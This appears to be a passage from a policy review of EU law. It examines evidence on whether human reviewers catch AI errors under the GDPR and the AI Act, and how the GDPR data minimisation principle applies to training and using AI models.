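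Official guidance on the subject is at an early stage. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the AI Act's Advisory Forum met on 16 November 2026 and discussed agents as a possible topic for its work. The Forum could usefully consider whether a deployer that writes detailed rules for an agent has substantially modified the system and so become its provider, a question Baum and colleagues leave open. If the answer is yes, a university could take on the provider's duties by trying to control its agent more carefully.

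## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

The oversight rules are based on the assumption that people with suitable tools, training and authority will notice bad AI outputs and correct them. Article 22 of the GDPR already relies on this assumption, and Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act will do so from 2 December 2027 at the earliest. Researchers have tested the assumption in experiments and in working offices, with mixed results.

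Reviewers can accept wrong outputs because they trust a system too much (automation bias) or reject correct ones because they distrust a machine's advice (algorithm aversion). A warning that makes reviewers more sceptical may therefore help them catch errors but also lead them to reject correct outputs.

### Experiments with recruiters and lenders

In 2023 the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service, tested whether people who worked in human resources or banking would stop an AI system from discriminating. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 of them in Italy and Germany, and reported the study in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

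The "applicants" were 528 members of the public who had added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a small loan to repay. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants, described by gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score, and chose one person from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

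Of the professionals, 460 decided alone. Another 474 received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 from a "generic" model that used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, but neither had much influence on individual choices. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, and the JRC's EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers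 "largely ignored AI advice".

Even this weak influence changed the outcome. Participants who decided alone favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI, and with the discriminatory AI it turned into a preference for men. The fair AI did not remove the bias in favour of Germans.

The pay scheme made this a severe test, because anyone who overrode the discriminatory AI to treat women fairly could expect to earn less, and nothing rewarded fairness. Real recruiters face a similar conflict, though discrimination law gives their employers a reason to care about fairness. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, the professionals put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their earlier decisions had been right.

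*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson et al., 2025) found much stronger reliance on AI. In the study, 528 people screened CVs for 16 occupations with simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with an unbiased one, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. The results probably differ from the JRC's partly because Wilson's candidates were equally qualified, which left participants few other grounds for choosing, whereas the JRC's applicants differed in education, income and interview score.

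Both experiments show that people can pass on a system's bias, but the likely size of this effect in a real hiring department is uncertain. Kaya and Bogers (2026) point out that few studies have compared the fairness of human, AI and AI-assisted hiring decisions.

Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes an online experiment in which 292 people worked on a prediction task and some could adjust an algorithm's recommendations. These participants were less likely to adjust recommendations with large errors than ones with small errors, and when they did adjust a large error, they tended to make a smaller change. Being able to adjust the recommendations made people more willing to use the algorithm, but it did not make their predictions more accurate.

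### Doctors and wrong AI advice

Medical experiments measure error correction more directly, because the researchers know the right diagnosis. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who each had at least 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

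Doctors given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. These doctors were clearly still susceptible to bad advice despite their training. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped, and it had no group that worked without AI.

Older experiments had similar results. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes two of them in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In one, a 2023 study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20%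 right and the most experienced about 46%.

In another 2023 study, 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites its finding that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors made with AI assistance. However, there were few such errors. Accuracy rose from 87.2% without AI to 96.4% with it, so automation bias caused fewer than two errors per 100 diagnoses, while total errors fell by about nine per 100.

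Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. If that pattern holds for deployed systems, a reviewer will on average add less as the system improves. But a reviewer who prevents a few very harmful errors may still reduce risk, which is the purpose of oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act.

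### Job-centre clerks, police officers and child-welfare staff

Field studies show how reviewers behave at work, with a backlog and a supervisor. The best-known European case comes from Poland, where from 2014 a computer sorted unemployed people into three profiles using 24 pieces of data. The profile determined what help they could apply for, and people in the third, about 30% of the total, could expect little help in practice. Clerks could change the result, but according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics showed that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases.

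A low override rate does not prove that reviewers are missing errors, since the rate would have been about right if the computer had been correct 99% of the time. But the staff did not think the system was that good. In a government evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. Clerks lacked the time to consider cases in detail and feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned their decision. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

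Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, also found that clerks were critical of the algorithm yet reluctant to overrule it. Some worked around it without openly correcting it. They had opportunities to do this because, for instance, they had to match a jobseeker's description of the main obstacle to finding work to one of 22 set answers, and a different choice could affect the score. Override statistics would not record such workarounds, so the 1% figure probably understates clerks' influence.

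Poland decided to abolish the system by December 2019, after its Constitutional Court ruled against the legal basis for the data used, so these figures are historical. *How Context Matters*, a July 2025 study of the same system, shifts the explanation from individual psychology to four kinds of factor that shape oversight by frontline staff: policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology. This is convincing in the Polish case, because better training against automation bias would not have helped a clerk who already distrusted the result but was afraid to change it.

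The EDPS also cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. Like the Polish figure, this one is ambiguous, because judging the officers' work requires knowing how often they agreed with the system when it was wrong.

A software fault caused the child-welfare risk tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to display some wrong scores. A 2020 study found that call screeners were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even though overriding the tool required a supervisor's approval. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute attributes good results to staff who can consider additional information and overrule the system, and notes that this works better when they have experience of deciding without it. HIIG, a Berlin research institute,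 concludes from a case study of credit lending that human judgement matters most in ambiguous cases.

### Conditions that changed the results

Explanations of the AI's output can help or harm. In a 2021 experiment, also described by the EDPS, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their choices became significantly less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. Researchers reported in The Parliament Magazine that their own participants did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice.

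Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), however, found that explanations could reduce overreliance when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and participants had money at stake. These results are compatible if explanations help when they make errors easier to check. For example, a loan officer who reads "Low income reduced this score" can compare the income with a payslip, but a fluent paragraph on why the applicant seems unreliable gives the officer nothing to check and may only increase their confidence.

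The evidence on workload comes mostly from observation. Polish clerks lacked time, and a 2017 paper on aviation that the EDPS cites found that time pressure can make automation bias worse. More time does not guarantee better review, though, since the doctors in Pakistan had over 12 minutes per case. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends that EU institutions set a maximum workload per shift and provide breaks after demanding decisions, but it does not suggest a number of cases.

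Training seems to work better when people experience the system's failures. The EDPS cites research in which seeing failures first-hand during training reduced automation bias, and it recommends practising on cases where the system was wrong. The evidence for general instruction about AI is weaker, as the trial in Pakistan suggests.

Reviewers can also record their own judgement before they see the AI output. The EDPS notes that some radiology departments encourage this, and that it can reduce automation bias. It prevents the output from shaping the reviewer's first impression and leaves a record of disagreements. However, the reviewer has to do the whole task, which removes much of the time saving that led the organisation to buy the system. That may be acceptable for a decision to take a child into care but not for 6,000 routine applications. The method is also unsuitable for urgent decisions.

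Incentives affect what reviewers look for. Participants in the JRC experiment earned money for choosing productive applicants, not for fairness. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019. Employees had the power to stop a wrong notice, but the EDPS reports that many processed notices without proper review because performance targets rewarded volume.

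### What laboratory studies cannot show

Most laboratory studies show reviewers far more AI errors than a usable system would make. Qazi and colleagues, for example, used a flawed set in which half of the recommendations were wrong. A bank or hospital would not keep a system that was wrong so often, so its reviewers look for rare errors among many correct outputs. When errors are rare, human review can make results worse instead of better.

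Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of wrong outputs but also wrongly changes 2% of correct ones. The table shows the effect on 10,000 cases.

| | Half of the outputs are wrong | 1% of the outputs are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs before review | 5,000 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs the reviewer misses | 2,000 | 40 |
| Correct outputs the reviewer spoils | 100 | 198 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 2,100 | 238 |

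The same reviewer removes more than half of the errors in the laboratory but more than doubles them at work. The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which they seldom are. The review might still be worthwhile if the 60 corrected errors were wrongful refusals of housing benefit and the 198 new ones were small overpayments. We cannot judge whether it is worthwhile from a laboratory result on how many errors people catch unless we also know how often they make correct outputs wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

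The rate at which real reviewers catch errors may also change with experience. People who rarely see an error tend to become less vigilant over months, which a single session cannot show. Airport security services address this with Threat Image Projection, software that inserts fake weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. The EDPS recommends using similar simulated errors with people who oversee automated decisions, provided the errors do not affect anyone's case.

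Laboratory conditions may also make reviewers look less capable than they are. Participants usually judge strangers from a few lines of text and cannot consult colleagues or phone the applicant. The screeners in Pennsylvania had information that the algorithm lacked, which is often the main reason to involve a person. In the JRC's follow-up interviews, professionals likewise said their strength was judging an applicant's particular situation, which the experiment did not let them do.

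### Whether oversight rules make flawed systems look safe

Ben Green (2021) argues that such evidence undermines rules that require human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he surveyed 41 policies, including Article 22 of the GDPR. He found that people are unable to perform the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms without fixing them, because an agency can point to its reviewers as proof of safety. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can also blame the reviewer.

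Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could proceed only if the public approved.

The EDPS's 2025 report identifies similar problems but keeps human oversight as one safeguard among several. It examines 12 common assumptions that it considers flawed. Two concern the technology: that a system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand unusual cases to a person. Seven concern how people and systems interact, such as the beliefs that automation does not influence human judgement, that explanations always improve oversight, and that reviewers can make up for a poor system. The other three are that reviewers know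 what to do, are able to do it and have suitable intentions.

The EDPS illustrates these assumptions with known failures, including fatal accidents with self-driving cars and Robodebt. These examples show that each assumption can be false, but not how often it is. The EDPS's most useful proposal is that organisations should presume a system is deciding by itself when reviewers rely heavily on its recommendations, and design their safeguards accordingly. This is practical advice, not an interpretation of the GDPR, though it resembles the Court of Justice's reasoning in *SCHUFA*.

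One reply to Green is that people can oversee AI under the right conditions, as the screeners in Pennsylvania did. Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight fails easily, but conclude that it should therefore be planned as part of a wider system of risk control, with designated people, allocated time and clear responsibilities. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the JRC's EU Policy Lab, also calls for a move from individual judgement to integrated systems that address both human and AI bias, and for giving decision-makers data on their own performance. Green's first stage would allow for such successes, since he asks agencies to provide evidence that oversight works, not to abandon it.

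The article in *The Parliament Magazine* takes up that demand for evidence under a headline calling for the AI Act to require tests of human oversight. The Act as adopted does not expressly require deployers to first prove by experiment that their reviewers catch errors, although deployers can run such tests themselves.

Another reply is that providers cannot use human oversight to excuse a poor system, because the AI Act also sets requirements for accuracy and data quality. The EDPS's 2026 checklist applies the same principle to EU institutions: a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly should be fixed before it is used. This is a good answer to Green in principle, but whether authorities will enforce it is unknown, since the high-risk requirements do not yet apply.

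Green's criticism is more persuasive against Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies now. If a bank adds a reviewer whose involvement counts as meaningful, Article 22 no longer covers its decisions, though the rest of the GDPR still does. The bank then has no duty under Article 22 to provide human intervention on request, even if the reviewer catches few errors or nobody has measured the reviewer's effect on the quality of its decisions.

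It is harder to establish whether oversight rules encourage the use of bad systems, because that depends on what agencies would do without the rules. Some might give up a doubtful algorithm if they could not point to a human reviewer, while others might use it with no reviewer at all. Green's survey of policies cannot show which response is more common, and the experiments do not address the question.

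His call for democratic approval goes beyond the AI Act. The Act's closest equivalent is the fundamental rights impact assessment. Certain deployers must describe their oversight measures in it and notify the market surveillance authority of the results. The assessment requires no public vote or hearing, and it will not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027.

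## Data minimisation and how much data a model needs

Rules on human involvement give organisations a reason to collect more data, because reviewers need information. A loan officer, for example, cannot properly judge an application without the applicant's file. The data minimisation principle in Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR limits this by allowing a controller to collect and use only personal data that are "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. The principle already applies, whether or not an AI system is high-risk, both when a developer trains the system on personal data and when an organisation uses it on real people.

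### The wording of Article 5(1)(c)

All three requirements depend on the purpose, so a controller has to state the purpose precisely before applying them. A bank that wants to "improve lending with AI" could justify almost any data. If it instead wants to estimate how likely an applicant is to miss three payments within two years, it can check whether each item of data serves that purpose.

**Adequate** data are sufficient for the purpose, so a controller may have to collect more. A bank that knows applicants' incomes but not their rents, for example, will overestimate what some of them can repay. The housing benefit system that mistook back wages for regular income needed one more field to distinguish one-off payments from regular ones. The controller still needs a legal basis for the extra collection, and if it cannot lawfully obtain adequate data, it has to narrow the purpose or give up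 the system. This problem is most acute for bias checks, which may need data on ethnic origin or health.

**Relevant** data have a real connection with the purpose. Machine learning makes this harder to judge because models find correlations that nobody expected. Suppose people who apply for loans at three in the morning default slightly more often. *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning* (Ganesh et al., 2024) expresses the principle mathematically and treats data as relevant if they contribute to the model's performance, so the time of application would qualify. EU law is sometimes narrower. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to use relevant information on consumers' income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. It excludes social networks as a source, even if someone's posts would help predict default.

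Under recital 39 of the GDPR, data are **limited to what is necessary** if the controller could not reasonably achieve the purpose without them. The limit applies to the number of people, the number of facts about each person and the level of detail. For example, a scoring tool may need an applicant's age but not their date of birth. The principle also bars controllers from collecting as much data as possible in case they become useful. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) notes that this restriction conflicts with many big-data business models.

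Shanmugam and colleagues, in *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws* (2021), mention two unresolved questions. The first is whether minimisation requires pseudonymisation, which replaces names and similar identifiers with codes. Article 25 of the GDPR gives pseudonymisation as an example of a measure for implementing minimisation, so a bank that could train its model on coded records needs a good reason to use names instead. The second is whether controllers should prefer ordinary data to sensitive data. They probably should when both work equally well, because using ordinary data is less intrusive.

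Collecting less data can improve a model. Finck and Biega point out in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) that the quality of training data can matter more for accuracy than its quantity, and that a smaller dataset needs less cleaning.

### Purpose limitation, storage limitation and data protection by design

Three other GDPR rules also restrict the use of data, and people often confuse them with minimisation.

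| Rule | What it governs | How a bank might break it |
|---|---|---|
| Data minimisation, Article 5(1)(c) | Which data the controller uses, and how much | It asks loan applicants for their phones' location history |
| Purpose limitation, Article 5(1)(b) | Reuse for an incompatible purpose | It searches loan files for people to whom it can sell life insurance |
| Storage limitation, Article 5(1)(e) | How long the data can identify people | It keeps rejected applications for 20 years in case they become useful |
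| Data protection by design and by default, Article 25 | How the controller builds and configures its processing | Its form shares optional information with the scoring tool unless the applicant objects |

Compliance with one rule does not ensure compliance with another. A bank may need an applicant's salary to calculate a credit score, but that does not allow it to use the salary for insurance advertising. A bank that deletes location data after a week still breaks Article 5(1)(c) if it never needed the data.

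Article 25 of the GDPR requires the controller to put the data protection principles into practice through technical and organisational measures, when it plans the processing and while it carries it out. The article does not bind a company that only supplies software and is not a controller. If a bank uses a tool that needs 60 facts about each applicant to run, the bank has to justify all 60 or choose another tool.

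### How the Court of Justice applies necessity

In *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), usually called *Schrems v Meta*, Austria's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether Meta could use all the data it had collected for targeted advertising. Meta had collected data about the activities of Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, on Facebook and on other websites. According to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-446/21* (2024), loading a page with a Facebook "like" button sent data to Meta even if the visitor never clicked it.

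The Court held that Article 5(1)(c) does not allow a controller to combine and analyse for targeted advertising all the personal data it obtains, with no time limit and "without distinction as to type of data". It treated minimisation as an expression of proportionality, so the intrusion must be reasonably proportionate to the aim. In the passages that the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch reproduces, the Court left the national court to assess how long Meta could reasonably keep the data, but ruled that keeping it indefinitely was disproportionate in any case. It also held that a controller may not collect data generally and indiscriminately.

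The legal news service Out-Law notes that the judgment still lets a controller process data for personalised advertising if the use is proportionate, the collection period is strictly necessary and storage ends when the purpose no longer requires the data. The Court did not say how many months would be acceptable or which types of data Meta had to exclude. Its answer also did not depend on whether more data made the advertisements more accurate, so an AI developer cannot prove necessity just by showing that a model performs better with more data.

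*Mousse contre Commission nationale de l’informatique et des libertés (CNIL), SNCF Connect* (2025), case C-394/23, concerned the French rail company SNCF Connect's requirement that online customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when buying a ticket. The association Mousse complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, which dismissed the complaint because it considered using such titles normal practice in correspondence.

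The Court disagreed. Under the strict necessity test from *Meta Platforms*, data must be more than useful for a contract. SNCF Connect could greet customers politely without indicating their gender. For marketing, first names and surnames seemed sufficient. Social custom did not make the title necessary, and neither did customers' right to object later, since a controller must show that it needs data before collecting them.

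SNCF Connect also argued that it needed the information for night trains, which have single-gender carriages, and for helping disabled passengers. The Court replied that the company could have asked only the customers who wanted those services. By the same reasoning, if business accounts improve a scoring tool's predictions only for self-employed applicants, a bank should not demand them from employees.

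According to the Court, processing is not necessary if less intrusive means could reasonably achieve the aim just as effectively. This test was easy to apply in *Mousse* because a neutral greeting works as well as a gendered one. It is harder to apply to training data, where each additional record usually helps a little less than the one before.

### The authorities' position on AI training

In Opinion 28/2024 on AI models, issued in December 2024, the EDPB said that using personal data is not necessary if a developer can achieve its purpose with a model that does not involve personal data. Otherwise, the developer must compare the planned volume of data with less intrusive alternatives that would be just as effective.

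In its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (7 July 2026), the EDPB states that minimisation does not prohibit training on large volumes of data, as long as the personal data among them are necessary. The developer has to assess whether they are necessary before it starts web scraping, which means using software to copy information from websites.

| Stage | Steps for the developer |
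|---|---|
| Before collection | Consider synthetic data, which a computer generates to resemble real data |
| | Define precise collection criteria and make an inventory of the data |
| | Filter out unnecessary categories, such as bank transactions or locations |
| | Exclude sites that typically contain such data or data on vulnerable people, such as social networks used mainly by minors |
| | Exclude sites that clearly oppose scraping, for example through a robots.txt file, which tells scrapers what they may copy |
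| During and after collection | Remove data with a recognisable format, such as telephone numbers |
| | Where feasible, replace real data with synthetic data, and anonymise or at least pseudonymise the rest |

The step on sites that oppose scraping does not fit well under minimisation, because a website owner's objection affects what users can reasonably expect but does not make the users' data any less necessary for the model. Synthetic data are also limited, because a developer often needs real data to generate them.

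The early steps matter most because, as the EDPB acknowledges, developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. The EDPB also accepts that those who scrape data may find it hard to know exactly which personal data they have collected. The National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomes this candour, but a developer that does not know what is in its dataset cannot show that all of it is necessary. Narrow collection criteria address this problem better than a promise to clean the data later.

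The American privacy group EPIC considers the draft too lenient. In October 2026 it urged the EDPB to state more firmly that scraping for AI training is nearly always illegal. It also criticised the draft for excluding data brokers that scrape data without intending to train AI. The second criticism is sound, because a broker may have collected far too much data long before an AI developer buys it. The broker must still comply with the GDPR, but the draft's detailed steps are not written for it.

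The draft covers scraping by private bodies, not training on an organisation's own records, so a bank that trains a model on its past loans can use the steps only by analogy. Precise criteria and early filtering make just as much sense for the bank, and they are easier to apply because it knows what its files contain.

Authorities also object to some training data regardless of its technical value. On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission said in its *Statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (2026) that training AI models on private communications does not comply with the GDPR. Several companies had planned to train models on messages that users' AI agents could read, but agreed not to. The Commission based its position on the serious intrusion into the private lives of users and others, including people who write to a user without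 knowing about the agent. It did not mention minimisation.

### When data or models are anonymous

Minimisation does not apply to anonymous data, which fall outside the GDPR, but removing names is seldom enough to make data anonymous. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (draft of 7 July 2026) say a controller can safely treat data as anonymous if they pass three tests, called No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. Broadly, nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it to other information or infer facts about that person from it. Data that fail a test may still be anonymous, but the controller has to examine them further. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October.

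Data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. Suppose a bank sends coded loan files to a software company and instructs it to train a model on them. The EDPB would treat the files as personal data for both, since the company acts for the bank and the bank can identify the customers. If the bank sends the same files to an independent university that has no realistic way to identify anyone, they may be anonymous for the university. They remain personal data for the bank, so it must limit what it sends.

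The controller can apply the tests to each recipient separately or use a simpler method that ignores differences in what recipients could find out. With the simpler method, the controller may protect data that are legally anonymous for some recipients, but it is less likely to treat personal data as anonymous.

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB concluded that a trained model can also contain personal data, even though it stores numbers rather than files. To treat a model as anonymous, the developer must show that the likelihood of extracting training data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant.

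### What recital 69 of the AI Act adds

Recital 69 of the AI Act confirms that data minimisation and data protection by design and by default apply to personal data throughout an AI system's lifecycle. The GDPR already required this, and a recital creates no duty of its own, but Recital 69 does list measures that providers can use. These include anonymisation, encryption and technology that brings the algorithm to the data, so that a provider can train a system without copying the raw data or transferring them between parties.

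Federated learning is the best-known example. Suppose five banks want to train a fraud model together. Each trains a copy on its own computers and sends only the changes in the model's parameters to a coordinator, which combines them. This helps with minimisation because no bank has to hand over customer files, but it does not prove that the data are necessary, and the banks may still train on more than they need. Staab and colleagues note in *SoK* (2025), a survey of minimisation in machine learning, that practitioners remain uncertain how federated learning and similar techniques relate to the legal principle.

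Recital 69 does not change the AI Act's data governance requirements. Those requirements will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, but controllers must already comply with the data minimisation principle.

### A formal definition

Researchers have tried to make "necessary" measurable. Suppose a bank has a set of records *R*, one for each past borrower, and a set of features *F*, such as income and existing debt. Let *E(R, F)* be the share of wrong predictions that a model trained on these data makes about borrowers it has not seen. Data minimisation then means finding the smallest subset of records *R′* and features *F′* for which

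*E(R′, F′) ≤ E(R, F) + ε*

Here ε (epsilon) is the extra error that the bank accepts in return for using less data. If the full dataset gives an error of 10% and ε is half a percentage point, the bank should use the smallest dataset that keeps the error at or below 10.5%.

Ganesh and colleagues derive a similar optimisation problem from six data protection laws around the world. They treat each piece of data as either collected or not, which makes the problem easier to state but leaves out the option of collecting less detail, such as an age band instead of an age. Simply counting the pieces of data also gives a diagnosis of depression the same weight as a postcode. A bank could give sensitive features more weight, but the law does not specify how much.

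To see how ε works, suppose the features are fixed and the error depends only on the number of records, *n*:

*error = 0.10 + n^(−0.5)*

| Records | Error | Wrong predictions per 100,000 applicants | Extra records for each error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 11% | 11,000 | – |
| 40,000 | 10.5% | 10,500 | 60 |
| 160,000 | 10.25% | 10,250 | 480 |

Each time the bank quadruples the number of records, the remaining gain halves. The last column shows how many more borrowers' files the bank needs for each error avoided per 100,000 applicants. That number rises from 60, when the bank goes from 10,000 to 40,000 records, to 480, when it goes from 40,000 to 160,000.

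If the full dataset has 160,000 records, the number the bank needs depends heavily on ε. It needs 40,000 records if ε is a quarter of a percentage point, about 81,600 if ε is a tenth of a point, and all 160,000 if ε is zero.

On this curve, adding records cannot bring the error below 10%. To go lower, the bank would need a better model or different information, such as applicants' rents. If the dataset has more people than the model needs but too few facts about each, the bank should therefore remove records and add a feature.

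### Whether the last quarter point is necessary

The case law can support either answer. *Mousse* allows more intrusive processing if the alternative would be less effective, and a model with an error of 10.5% is less effective than one with 10.25%. Read literally, *Mousse* would let the bank use all 160,000 records. Because extra data always reduce the error slightly on this curve, the same reading would allow 640,000 records to reach 10.125%, and then more, so minimisation would never limit the number of records.

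The better reading follows *Schrems v Meta*, in which the Court treated minimisation as a matter of proportionality. Some improvements are too small to justify the extra intrusion, so ε should normally be above zero. The word "reasonably" in the *Mousse* test allows this.

How far above zero depends partly on how many applicants the bank assesses and where the extra 120,000 records come from. A bank that assesses a million applicants a year would avoid 2,500 wrong predictions with the last quarter point of accuracy, while one that assesses 2,000 would avoid five. If the large bank already holds the extra records lawfully and can train on coded copies, the improvement probably justifies their use. Buying the bank statements of 120,000 people who have never dealt with the bank would be much harder to justify.

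The controller makes this decision first, and Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires it to be able to demonstrate that it complies. A data protection authority can then disagree, and a court can review the authority's decision. No EU authority appears to have set a general value for ε. When a software company trains the model for its own purposes, it chooses how much training data to use, and the bank that buys the model is responsible for the data the bank collects from applicants.

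The bank must also be able to measure the improvement it relies on, because a controller that cannot tell whether the extra data helped will struggle to show that the data were necessary. If the bank tests a model with an error of about 10% on 10,000 past loans, chance typically moves the measured error by about 0.3 percentage points in either direction, which is more than the improvement it wants to prove. Testing both models on the same loans reduces the uncertainty, but the bank may still need a larger test set.

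### What experiments have found

Asia Biega and colleagues started much of this research in 2020 with *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*. They tested recommendation systems on film ratings from MovieLens and place ratings from Google. They gave the systems only part of some users' rating histories and measured how much worse the recommendations became.

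The average loss was often small, but some users lost much more than others. The formula above can miss these differences because it uses the average error. A bank could remove half its records with almost no effect on the average error while making predictions much worse for a small group, such as recent immigrants with short credit histories. Biega and colleagues therefore distinguished minimisation that preserves average performance from minimisation that preserves performance for each user. Preserving it for each user protects small groups better, but the system can remove less data.

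Other studies reduce the data a trained model needs about each new person. In *Data Minimization for GDPR Compliance in Machine Learning Models* (2020), Goldsteen and colleagues removed exact values or replaced them with broader ranges. If a credit model treats everyone between 35 and 50 alike, the bank can ask for an age band instead of an exact age. In some cases accuracy stayed the same, and the method could remove more detail if the user accepted a small loss of accuracy.

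In *Data Minimization at Inference Time* (2023), Cuong Tran and Ferdinando Fioretto describe a system that requests one piece of information about a person at a time and stops when more is unlikely to change the result. In some of their tests, people could disclose as little as 10% of their information without reducing accuracy. A lender could similarly approve an applicant with a high income and no debts after a few questions, and ask for more only in doubtful cases.

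These results suggest that a bank should review its application form before its training archive, because removing an unnecessary question protects every future applicant, whereas removing 1,000 old records protects only the people in those records. How much data a lender can cut will vary, because researchers mostly used public datasets and a lender may need some facts for purposes other than prediction, such as checking an applicant's identity.

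### Why less data need not mean more privacy

Ganesh and colleagues also tested whether minimisation protected the people in the data, by simulating attackers who tried to identify them in minimised datasets or reconstruct the removed values. The privacy gained did not match the amount of data removed. The data an algorithm keeps because it is most useful for prediction may also be the most useful to an attacker.

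Making one feature less precise can protect people more than deleting many others. Suppose a dataset covers all 20,000 working-age adults in a town, and the controller deletes names, addresses and 30 other features but keeps sex and date of birth. If birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, there are 43,800 combinations of sex and date, and about 63% of the adults have a unique one. Anyone who knows their sex and date of birth can find their records. If the controller also reduces date of birth to year of birth, about 167 people share each combination.

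Removing records also has limits as a way to protect privacy. Luc Rocher and colleagues (2019) estimated that 15 demographic attributes would be enough to correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset, even one containing only a sample of the population. A smaller training set can also lead a model to fit each remaining record more closely, which may make it easier to tell whether a particular person's data were used in training.

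Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2022) removed the records most exposed to this kind of attack from the training data of image classifiers. Other records that had been safe then became vulnerable. The researchers called this the "privacy onion effect".

Some privacy techniques need more data. Differential privacy adds calibrated random noise during training so that no individual record has much influence on the model. The noise reduces accuracy, and a developer can often compensate by training on more people's data. Suppose a bank can train on 40,000 records without differential privacy or 160,000 with it. With the second option, the finished model exposes each borrower less, but the bank has to process the data of four times as many borrowers. Article 5(1)(c) does not rank these risks, and the formula does not either, because it measures only the amount of data.

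Minimisation is still useful, because nobody can steal or misuse data that the controller never collected. But a smaller dataset does not show that the remaining data is secure, and the controller must meet the separate security requirement in Article 5(1)(f) of the GDPR.

### Deciding before training

The strongest practical objection to data minimisation in AI is that nobody knows which data a model needs until someone has trained it. Machine learning is valuable partly because it finds patterns that people did not expect. The formula has the same problem, since a bank must first train a model on all its data, including the data it was supposed to avoid processing, to calculate the baseline error for comparing smaller datasets.

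The objection justifies some experimentation, but not unlimited collection. Article 25 of the GDPR requires controllers to apply the data protection principles both when they plan the processing and while it takes place, so they can start with a reasonable estimate and correct it. A bank could use 5,000 coded files to test whether employment history improves its predictions before asking every applicant for it. If it does not help, the bank deletes it from the test data and leaves it off the form.

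Shanmugam and colleagues developed FIDO, a system for deciding how many records to collect. It collects data in stages, uses the results so far to estimate how much more data would improve the model, and stops when the expected improvement is too small. Its estimates were accurate across several datasets. Many other methods of projecting performance from early results systematically overestimated the benefit of more data, which is a reason to be cautious when a developer predicts that the next million records will make a large difference.

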